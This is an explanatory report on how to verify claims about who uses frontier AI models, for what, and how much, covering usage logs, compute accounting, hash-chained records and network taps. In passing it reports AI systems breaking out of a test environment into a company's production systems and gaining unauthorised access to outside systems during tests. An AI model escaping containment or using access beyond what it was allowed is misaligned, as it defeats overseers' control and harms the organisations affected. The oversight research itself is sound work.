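# Verifying who uses a frontier AI model, for what, and how much

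## What a claim about a model's use covers, and who checks it

Verifying AI use means checking a developer's promises about who uses the powerful AI model it runs, for what purposes and how much. A regulator, a rival company or a foreign state might want more evidence than the developer's word. Research on the problem is young and borrows much of its vocabulary from computer security and nuclear arms control.

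Anthropic's April 2026 promise to limit who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and for what, illustrates what a verifier would have to check. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, kept the model off general sale because it was so good at finding software flaws that the company feared a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and could reach it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon admitted only organisations on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*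 (2026).

Customer lists and login records can't fully show whether Anthropic kept this promise. A customer list shows whom the company meant to serve, and login records show which accounts sent requests, but not who was using those accounts. Later that month, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model continuously since its release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. If the report was right, the outsiders could have had access even if every allow-list was correct. A list of users also can't show whether the partners' engineers used the model only for defence, or what Anthropic's own staff did with it.

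### How a request reaches the model and comes back

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which average a little less than an English word, and providers usually bill by the token. Mythos Preview, for example, cost participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

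Suppose an engineer at a partner bank wants the model to look for flaws in a program. The engineer's software sends the code, an instruction and a secret key that identifies the bank's account to an API gateway, the server between customers and the model. The gateway checks the key, checks that the account may use this model, and starts a record with the account, the time and the number of tokens. Then it passes the request to a cluster of AI chips that hold the model's weights. The chips process the input, compute one token of the answer, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The answer returns through the gateway, which adds it to the record. Because each token takes computation, an inspector can compare the tokens on record with the work the chips could have done, which is called compute accounting.

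If the engineer uses Amazon's platform instead, Amazon's gateway grants access and Amazon holds that record. How much of the text is kept depends on the contract. For the current model in the line, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for safety monitoring, but lets some eligible security customers keep an existing arrangement under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs.

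Internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer, can bypass the customer gateway. A researcher, or an AI agent doing research, may go through an internal gateway with looser rules, or may load the weights onto research chips and run them with no gateway at all. The chips do the same work as they would for a customer, but the customer gateway has no record of it.

### Four kinds of claim

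Some claims concern *who* may use a model. In June 2026, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic had already taken two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive blocking their use by foreign nationals. An inspector can check the first restriction by comparing a list of approved customers with a list of accounts. A list of accounts is not enough to check the second, because one company account may serve employees of several nationalities.

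Claims about *purpose* are harder to verify from a record, because a defender's request to find a flaw in a program looks much like an attacker's. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. It sells the same underlying model more widely as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. An inspector who proved which weights were on a chip would still not know which product a customer had received.

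A claim about *how much* a model is used states the amount in tokens, in hours of chip time or as a share of all computation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies devote at least a set share of their computation, 70 per cent in its example, to inference for outside users. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research whose code and outputs the companies publish, with limited exceptions. The rule is meant to limit what remains for everything else, about 5 per cent, because that includes training stronger models. It also gives a company a reason to pass off its own research as customer traffic, so checking the volume of use also requires checking who the customers are.

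The last kind of claim concerns *use by the developer itself*. Lifland and colleagues also propose that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Here the developer uses the model, controls access to it and keeps the records. A sale to a bank leaves an invoice and the bank's own records, but an internal research run may leave nothing outside the company. The inspector also has to recognise research in the records. The same proposals include a ceiling on risk enforced by outside assessors, which would also require auditors to identify the interactions in which an AI is automating AI research.

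### Who does the checking

In technical papers, the prover is the party making the claim, here the developer, and the verifier is the party that relies on the claim and wants it checked. In an international agreement, a government may be the prover instead and answer for the companies on its territory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Its examples of what parties might verify include a system's uses at inference time and the size of the computing resources behind them.

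An automated inspector would do much of the work, partly because of the volume of material. The inspector is software, usually including an AI model, that examines the evidence and returns a limited verdict. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. At the listed price, the full amount would buy 800 billion tokens of output if participants spent it on nothing else. A person reading 250 words a minute, at three-quarters of a word per token, would need about 20,000 working years to read them.

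Reading a small sample also doesn't help much when violations are rare. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including an incident.

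Secrecy is the other reason. Usage records hold customers' code and the developer's research, and a human inspector can't forget them after reading them. The nonprofit evaluator METR faced a mild form of this problem when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust that METR, whose staff saw the evidence, drew the right conclusions from it. That may be enough when a respected nonprofit reports to the public, but it is hard to imagine the US and Chinese governments accepting it.

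With software, both sides could read the inspector's code beforehand, run it on a machine that both have secured, and release only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe such arrangements in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They would allow either fixed tests or open-ended questioning by people or AI agents, and they note that people pose the greater confidentiality problem. The parties can erase an AI agent when it has finished, but they have to trust the machine it ran on. Confidential computing is a chip feature that would let two parties run agreed code on data neither shows the other, but the UN board doubts that it is secure against everything a state could attempt.

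### Whether the declaration is true, and whether it is complete

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, start from a confidential declaration in which the developer reports what computing clusters it has and what it did with them. The verifier must then establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both hold, all use complies. Each part has further parts, because a developer can break a rule in more than one way.

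| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a developer could fail it with a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses happened as declared | The records show one model answering a customer; the chips ran another |
| 1.B | Declared uses have the required properties | The records are honest, and include a customer without approval |
| 2.A | Known clusters had no undeclared uses | Research agents ran the model on the same chips, off the record |
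| 2.B | There are no undeclared clusters | A copy of the weights runs in a data centre nobody reported |

A developer intent on cheating will target whichever subgoal gives it the best odds of avoiding detection. If a verifier would catch false records 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, its chance of catching a careful cheat is close to 30 per cent, and more work on the records would not raise it. Narrower claims can require less evidence. A developer can show that 70 per cent of a known stock of chips served outside customers without explaining the other 30 per cent, but it has to account for everything to show that nobody else used a model.

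The paper proposes six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four subgoals by itself so that one can make up for another's failure:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

States could begin the three personnel-based layers with little preparation. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably still get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about the timetable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they think states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The expert estimates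 that the UN board collected on hardware-based methods ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US and Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and in need of testing.

For promises like Anthropic's, the scale of use the framework covers matters more than its timetable. Baker and colleagues aim to cover large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The outsiders who reportedly got into Mythos Preview would have needed far less computing power. Their use would fall within the power meters' margin of error, and only the chip features and network taps might reveal it. The framework therefore works best for claims about volume and for heavy internal use. Claims about who uses a model and for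 what purpose depend much more on access records and the content of requests.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Developers now routinely make claims about named users because they restrict some releases. For models that are never released, the claims concern internal use. In July, an unreleased OpenAI research system, together with GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI described the research system as an internal-only prototype that it had since deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access. This claim about internal use relies on OpenAI's own account.

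The larger pressure comes from proposals to slow AI development. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They worried most about AI that automates AI research. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want someone neutral to verify that their rivals are slowing too.

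By September the chief executives had joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles that remain despite this agreement in principle, which are competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

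Current proposals raise the question of how AI companies use their models internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computation. Embedded outside evaluators are to check these figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Such a limit restrains what a company trains, so the company would need to make a separate claim about how heavily it uses the models it already has.

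There is also disagreement about who the verifier would be. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) emphasises principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) summarises one of them as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) replies that national rules will not provide enough time and that a deal with China is probably necessary. Under a national law, the verifier could be a regulator with the power to demand records and send in inspectors. Under a deal with China, a Chinese verifier checking an American laboratory, or the reverse, would have only the access the agreement gave it and good reason to suspect that something was missing.

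## Writing a claim that can be checked

A verifier can only test a promise that is precise enough for the developer to break. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team meant to work out how to control the most dangerous forms of AI. Quartz reported that the promise covered four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received those resources. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

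Even with complete records, an inspector would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. If 20 per cent meant a share of each month's computation, the company had been far short from the start. If it meant a total to reach within four years, OpenAI still had more than three years to deliver it, though it no longer had the team. The inspector would also have needed to know whether to count only the chips OpenAI had in 2023 or also those it bought afterwards.

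Baker and colleagues say their methods can check a rule if its drafters can state it as measurable properties of models, data and code. For instance, drafters could restate a promise to stop deploying a dangerous model as a rule that the model produces no new output. Baker and colleagues leave open the separate problem of whether such a rule achieves what its drafters wanted. For a claim about use, the drafters have to specify the model, the users, the purposes, the unit of measurement, the period, the sites and any exemptions.

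### An invented declaration

The declaration below is an invented example with round numbers. A developer runs 10,000 accelerators (AI chips), each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The model has 200 billion active parameters, the weights used to compute each token. The developer and the verifier agree on the rules before a 30-day period begins, and the developer reports its figures when the period ends.

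| Part | Rule agreed beforehand | Developer's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed set of weights, with no altered versions | Every session ran these weights |
| Users | 40 named organisations and the developer's own staff, including the AI agents they run | 20 million sessions, all by these users |
| Purpose | No writing of working attack code for a computer system whose owner has not agreed to a test | No such session |
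| Amount | Internal use, by the developer or on its behalf, of at most 20 per cent of all tokens | 8 trillion tokens, 1.5 trillion of them internal (18.75 per cent) |
| Period | 30 days, with fixed dates | The same 30 days |
| Sites | One data centre, whose 10,000 accelerators run nothing else | No copy of the weights ran elsewhere |
| Exemptions | None; tests and evaluations count as internal use | None |

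The sessions are long, at 400,000 tokens on average, because most of them are AI agents that reread their earlier work at every step.

### What each choice makes easier, and what it lets through

An exact fingerprint makes the *model* easy to check. The developer runs the file of weights through a standard function that produces a short string, the fingerprint, and gives it to the verifier, who can't recover the weights from it. The string is a commitment because if the developer changes even one weight, the file no longer matches it.

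The same strictness leaves a gap, because a developer could train the model slightly further, compress it, or train a smaller model to imitate it, and each result would have a new fingerprint outside the claim. The version left out may be the riskier one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies use these models in research but do not offer them to the public. Adding "and all derivatives" to the claim would cover such versions, but a fingerprint can't show that one model descends from another, so the inspector would also need training records. The invented developer avoids the problem by promising to run no other version, which makes any other fingerprint on its chips a breach.

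Checking accounts against a list of *users* is easy, but anyone the 40 organisations let in will pass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stricter check, modelled on banking rules, in which a cloud provider verifies a customer's identity, key personnel, stated purpose and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer). This might expose a shell company, but it wouldn't detect an employee who shares a password.

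The drafters also have to decide whether a break-in counts as a breach. An inspector can test a promise to *admit* only listed users by checking contracts and access settings. But if the developer promises that only listed users will *use* the model, a single intruder makes the claim false, however careful the developer was. Outsiders' reported access to Mythos Preview would have broken the second promise but not necessarily the first. The invented declaration makes the second, stricter promise, and it treats contractors as outsiders unless their firm is among the 40.

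The choice of *unit* can determine whether a developer is under its cap. Gateways already count tokens, but a token takes more computation on a large model than on a small one. Chip-hours reflect that difference, but they also depend on how the developer runs its chips, which handle many requests at once and spend more time per token when few requests are waiting. If the invented developer's own requests took twice as much chip time per token as its customers' requests, its internal share of 18.75 per cent in tokens would be about 32 per cent in chip-hours. Operations, the individual steps of arithmetic, are the closest measure of the work done, but an inspector usually has to estimate them from the number of tokens and the size of the model.

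A company that uses several kinds of chip also needs a rate for converting between them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computation. The companies would convert all chip time into hours on a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and disclose the conversion ratios.

A claim that gives a percentage has to specify what it is a percentage of. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its computation for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. The first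 figure is a share of research computation in one week and the second is a share of spending over six months, so they can't be combined to find how much of Anthropic's total computation went on safety.

Developers can also meet a percentage cap by inflating the total. Under a 20 per cent cap, every four extra tokens of customer traffic, useful or not, allow one more internal token. A fixed cap of 1.6 trillion tokens would remove that incentive, but the parties would have to revise it as the business grew.

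A long *period* requires fewer reports but lets a developer use its whole allowance at once. If the chips worked at a steady rate, the invented developer could turn away every customer for six days, give its researchers the entire cluster, and still comply. It could do this for twelve days in a row by using one period's allowance at the end and the next period's at the start. With the two-week reports that Dean and Larsen suggest, each six-day block would shrink to just under three days.

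Limiting a claim to certain sites makes it much easier to verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to fingerprint and timestamp all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the developer can show later that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The paper doesn't cover undeclared chips elsewhere. A promise about who uses a model has to cover them, because one copy on other chips is enough to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats monitoring inference as difficult because the verifier has to know about every copy. One approach it considers promising is to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and then watch that data centre closely.

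Exemptions make a claim easier to agree on but harder to check. If states exempt military use, they are unlikely to let an inspector read military sessions, so the inspector can't tell whether other work has been labelled military. A size limit would at least restrict how much other work could be hidden this way. In the invented example, an exemption for 1 per cent of tokens would cover at most 80 billion, provided the inspector could still count them.

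Some exemptions remove only part of the record. In Dean and Larsen's log format, an entry for a customer's session lists the account, the type of chip, the time, the model and the number of tokens. It also includes a transcript unless the customer's contract rules out storing one, an arrangement called zero data retention. An inspector can still count the tokens such a customer used but can't check from the log what they were used for.

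### Permitted models and forbidden uses

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes sample rules for an agreement between the United States, China and other states. One rule allows a developer to deploy an AI system, even purely internally, only if it is on a list of permitted systems. Another creates a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and help for unapproved users in high-risk fields such as biological and chemical weapons.

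Checking the list of permitted systems is a matching task. The sample rules also require developers to give an independent body commitments to every saved version of a model and to the software around it. Once inspectors have established which weights produced an output, they compare the fingerprint of those weights with the fingerprints on the list, and any two inspectors should get the same answer. People still have to judge whether a new system belongs on the list, perhaps from its results on an agreed set of tests, but they make that judgement once for each system and can take days over it.

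An inspector looking for forbidden uses has to judge every session it examines. The rule on weapons-related help, for instance, depends on the user as well as the content, so the same answer can break the rule for one customer but not for another. An automated inspector that wrongly flagged only one innocent session in 1,000 would still raise about 20,000 false alarms across the hypothetical developer's 20 million sessions.

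A claim that lists purposes is hard to check whether it permits or forbids them. Anthropic's promise about Mythos Preview permitted defensive security work, and it is as hard to check as a ban would be. Permitted and forbidden lists do differ in how they treat anything new. A new model stays off the permitted list until somebody approves it, while a forbidden list allows a new kind of harmful use until somebody thinks to ban it.

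Drafters can sometimes replace a purpose with something an inspector can observe. The invented declaration could ban all working attack code, whether or not the target's owner had agreed to a test. The inspector could then run suspect code on a test machine without finding out who owned the target. But defenders often write such code to prove that a flaw is real, so the simpler rule would block some of the work the model is meant for. It would also let through an attacker who asked the model for everything except the last few lines.

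Cankaya considers using a permitted model for forbidden work the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch unlisted models and secret training. That argument is plausible only for chips whose traffic the system captures. Cankaya also considers totals, such as the share of computation spent on training, too coarse for rules like these. To check a claim about purposes, a verifier therefore needs evidence about individual sessions.

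### Two definitions of internal deployment

The result of a check can depend on how "internal" is defined. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* because it leaves out models that a company both sells and relies on for its own sensitive work. They count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operating infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating models. They call a model that only its developer can use an "unreleased model" and would study its particular risks separately.

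The two definitions can produce opposite results when applied to the same records. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what share of their internal inference runs on internally deployed models, averaged over a month. The invented developer runs one model, which it also provides to 40 organisations. Its share is 0 per cent if "internal" means exclusive to the developer, because it then has no internally deployed model. The share is 100 per cent if "internal" means used for privileged tasks and its staff use the model for any AI research.

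A test of exclusive internal access is easier to check, but a developer can escape it more easily, by giving one outside customer access. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Under their definition, that internal deployment ended on the day of release, even if staff kept using the model exactly as before. The definition partly guards against this because it applies to AI systems, which include prompts and databases as well as weights. A special in-house version could therefore still count as internal while the ordinary version was on sale. Charnock and colleagues' definition is harder to escape, but an inspector has to recognise privileged tasks to apply it.

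A cap on tokens also requires deciding which sessions count, because both definitions classify only models or systems. Suppose lawyers and sales staff used 400 billion of the invented developer's 1.5 trillion internal tokens. If only privileged tasks counted towards the cap, the internal share would fall from 18.75 to 13.75 per cent. Dean and Larsen count all inference a company runs for its own use, including evaluations, coding agents and the practice runs from which a model learns. They then separate out the work that makes AI more capable, but admit they have no crisp definition of it.

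The invented declaration avoids that last step by counting every session run by the developer or on its behalf, whatever the task. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a loophole in which a model on sale to outsiders does AI research and the company then brings the results back in. The words "on its behalf" cover this case. If one of the 40 organisations did such research for the developer, its tokens would count as internal even though it had paid for them as a customer.

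### What would prove the declaration false

The invented declaration contains seven separate propositions. Each needs its own test, because different evidence would refute it.

| Proposition | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The declared weights produced every recorded output | An inspector reruns a recorded input on those weights and gets an output too different for rounding errors to explain |
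| The records include every session | A customer holds a record of a session that the developer's log lacks |
| Only the 40 organisations and the developer's staff used the model | Anyone else ran a session, even with a stolen key |
| Internal use was at most 20 per cent | More than 100 billion tokens recorded as customer use were really the developer's own |
| Nobody used the model for the forbidden purpose | A session produced working attack code, and the target's owner had not agreed to a test |
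| The accelerators ran nothing else | Network traffic or memory shows training or another model at work |
| The weights ran nowhere else | A copy was in use on any other chip |

The reported 1.5 trillion internal tokens are 100 billion below the cap of 1.6 trillion. That gap is only about 1.5 per cent of the customers' 6.5 trillion tokens, so an inspector who could classify customer traffic only to within 2 per cent could not confirm that the developer had kept to the cap. Internal sessions missing from the log would add to the total as well as to internal use, so it would take more than 125 billion unrecorded internal tokens to break the cap. At 125 billion, internal use would be 1.625 trillion tokens out of 8.125 trillion, which is exactly 20 per cent.

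A clean sample can't prove a claim about "every" session or "nobody", though one counterexample can refute it. By Cankaya's calculation, 3,000 random checks that find no violations give 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of sessions break the rule, as long as each check would catch a violation if there were one. In the invented example, up to 20,000 sessions could still break it. The parties could allow for this by promising only that fewer than one session in 1,000 will be a violation. That might be acceptable for petty fraud, but hardly for help with a biological weapon.

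Random checks of this kind also cover only the sessions in the log. To refute the claim that the log is complete, or that no copy of the weights ran elsewhere, an inspector needs evidence from outside the developer's log, such as customers' own records, measurements at the data centre or staff testimony.

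## Finding the channels of use and securing their records

Before testing any records, an inspector needs a list of every route to the model. Each route has its own log, and any amount of use could pass unseen through a route missing from the list. The inspector can start from the weights, because every request ends at a machine that has loaded them. The first step is to ask which machines have permission to read the weights file, and the next is to find out who can send requests to those machines. A route counts as a monitored channel only if its use leaves records the inspector can examine.

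### Who keeps which log

Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's developer documentation describe what each company keeps when customers use its models. Neither covers use by the companies' own staff or on machines that a customer runs, so the last three rows below list what such systems usually record.

| Route | Who keeps the log | What it normally holds | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
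| Developer's apps | Developer; some business customers can export copies | Account, time, model and conversations, for a period that often depends on the customer's settings | Who was at the keyboard |
| Developer's API | Developer | Account, time, model version and token counts; text for about 30 days or not at all, depending on the model and the contract | The people or programs behind a customer's key |
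| Cloud platform that runs the model itself, such as Amazon Bedrock | Cloud provider | Much the same as the API log, with any stored text in the provider's hands | Use of the model by any other route |
| Dedicated or on-premises installation | Whoever runs the machines, often the customer | Whatever the contract requires | Use while logging was off, or of a second copy of the weights |
| Developer's internal tools | Developer | Staff member or AI agent, time, model version and token counts, often with the text | Work that went round the internal gateway |
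| Research clusters | Developer | The job, its owner, the chips it used, and when it started and finished | Prompts and token counts, unless the researcher's own code saved them |

Research clusters keep the least detailed logs. If a researcher has the model write training data for a week, the cluster's log may contain a single line for the whole job, with no record of sessions or tokens. The invented developer has promised to count such work towards its 20 per cent cap, so it would have to build token counters into its research software.

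A single cloud provider can offer the same model through services whose records are held by different companies. Amazon offers Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data and, according to Anthropic's guidance, keeps any text retained for safety monitoring. It also offers Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data and keeps the text. Google Cloud likewise has one version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. An inspector who asked only Anthropic for records would miss any text kept from Bedrock sessions.

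How long the text is kept also depends on the route. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and the results of its automated classifiers. Anthropic normally stores no text from its API, and the 30-day rule for Mythos 5.2 is an exception for its most capable models. If its safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, regardless of the contract. For business customers that use its compliance records, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines are kept for six years by default.

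A 30-day retention period is too short for a declaration that covers 30 days. If the invented developer deleted text after 30 days, an inspector who arrived a week after the declared period ended would find no text from its first seven days. At a steady rate of use, the missing text would cover about 4.7 million of the 20 million sessions. The parties therefore need to agree on a longer retention period before the first session begins.

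Zero data retention removes the text but leaves many other records. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing as "system data", separate from customers' content. It also keeps audit logs of changes to users, access keys and settings, which zero retention does not affect. These records would show an inspector who held each key. A later section covers what traffic without text can reveal about purpose. Some text can also remain. Anthropic's older zero-retention agreements don't cover uploaded files or batch jobs, and Anthropic stores the batch jobs for 29 days.

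Newer arrangements give customers control of the text. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related sessions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The customer either stores the data or holds the encryption keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic now has a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the data used to detect misuse can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys.

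This could help a verifier, because a developer can't quietly rewrite text that it doesn't hold. But the invented developer's 40 organisations might then each have their own store and their own lawyers, and a customer that had misused the model would hold the evidence of its own misuse.

### What to set against the developer's log

A developer's own log proves little by itself, because the developer can delete entries, relabel them or never record them. Even with full access to the log, an inspector couldn't tell whether this had happened. The inspector needs a second count to compare with the log, preferably from someone who would lose out by helping the developer cheat.

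Customers' bills are the easiest records to get. Customers don't want to pay for tokens they never used, and the developer wants to charge for all the tokens they did use. Suppose the invented developer disguised 150 billion tokens of its own research, enough to put it over its cap, as customer traffic. If all 40 organisations paid by the token and produced their bills, the bills would add up to 150 billion fewer tokens than the 6.5 trillion in the log. The check is much weaker where customers have free credits or pay a flat fee, and it fails if a customer agrees to let the developer record its research under that customer's name.

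Invoices from cloud companies can help in two ways. A company that resells the model has its own count of what it sold, separate from the developer's. A company that rents chips to the developer bills for chip time regardless of what the chips ran, so its invoices can reveal a cluster that the developer left off its list, but not what the cluster did. Neither kind of invoice covers chips that the developer owns.

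Inside the data centre, a load balancer spreads incoming requests across many servers and counts them. If it passed on more requests than the gateway recorded, some records are missing. Because the same company runs both systems and can alter both, this comparison is better at catching a fault, or one employee acting alone, than a company that has decided to cheat.

Network traffic is harder for the developer to falsify, because the verifier can install its own device on the cable. A byte count alone is still poor evidence, since a model's answers and a file download may be the same size. The verifier must be able to show later what the bytes were, without having read them at the time.

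### Fixing a record before anyone asks for it

Hashing makes this possible. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, of the kind the invented developer already uses to fix its weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer can treat its usage log similarly:

1. When a session ends, the gateway writes the record, adds a long random number and hashes the two together. Without the random number, a verifier who knew the format could hash every likely combination of account, time and token count until one matched.
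2. The gateway combines the result with the hash of the previous entry and hashes them again. If *r* is the hash of the new record and *H* the hash function, the *n*th entry is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ). Each entry therefore depends on all the earlier ones.
3. Every hour, the developer sends the latest hash to the verifier, who stores it with the time it arrived.

The result is an append-only log, meaning the developer can add entries but can't change old ones unnoticed. Suppose on day 20 the developer sees it will exceed its cap and relabels an internal session from day 3 as a customer's. This changes the record's hash and every later entry, so the log no longer matches the strings the verifier has held since day 3.

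The verifier can check one session without the whole log if the developer arranges the records in a Merkle tree. To build one, the developer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains. With 20 million sessions, the developer could prove that a particular session was in the tree by revealing its record and about 25 hashes.

The scheme depends on the developer committing to its records early. A developer that sends a hash every hour has to decide which sessions to falsify almost as they happen, before it knows its monthly total or which records the verifier will ask to see. If it sent only one hash at the end of the month, it would have the whole month to edit the records.

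But a hash chain only reveals changes made after the developer writes an entry. It doesn't reveal that the gateway labeled a session falsely from the start or never recorded it. An omitted session leaves no gap in the chain because the gateway also numbers the entries. Customers can detect some omissions by checking that their own sessions are in the committed log, but nobody outside the company can do the same for its internal sessions.

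### One request through a network tap

To deal with omissions, Cankaya's design has a network tap outside the developer's gateway make the commitments. The tap would sit on the link between the outside world and a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and guards and sensors would make sure that the group has no other connection.

Suppose the bank's engineer from the first section again asks the model to find flaws in a program.

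1. **Tap.** The request travels down the cable to the chips and the answer comes back. The tap sees both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' remote logins. It makes no attempt to pick the request out.
2. **Hash.** The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and hashes each group. It sends the hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the developer receives them as well. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap itself adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
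3. **Manifest.** The developer keeps the traffic, or enough to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each run of hashes contains. One line might state that a certain run holds the answer to a certain request. The manifest is only the developer's claim, and the verifier doesn't have to believe it.
4. **Challenge.** Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the bank's request happens to be among them. The developer has to put the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical settings into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
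5. **Disclosure.** Each side's computers check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, run the inference again, and screen the session for breaches of the rules. They release a result only if they agree. By default it might be no more than the list of hashes they checked. If they found a breach, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The process can stop early for three reasons, which Cankaya treats differently. If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different output, either the developer's claim was false or there was a technical error, and the parties have to investigate. If the two sides' computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement starts an investigation. One side could cause such faults on purpose, each leaking one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance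 how many to tolerate.

Unlike a hashed gateway log, the tap still produces hashes for a session that the developer leaves out of its manifest. If the verifier challenges those hashes, the developer has to explain them. It can invent innocent traffic to explain them, but that traffic would have to produce exactly the same hashes.

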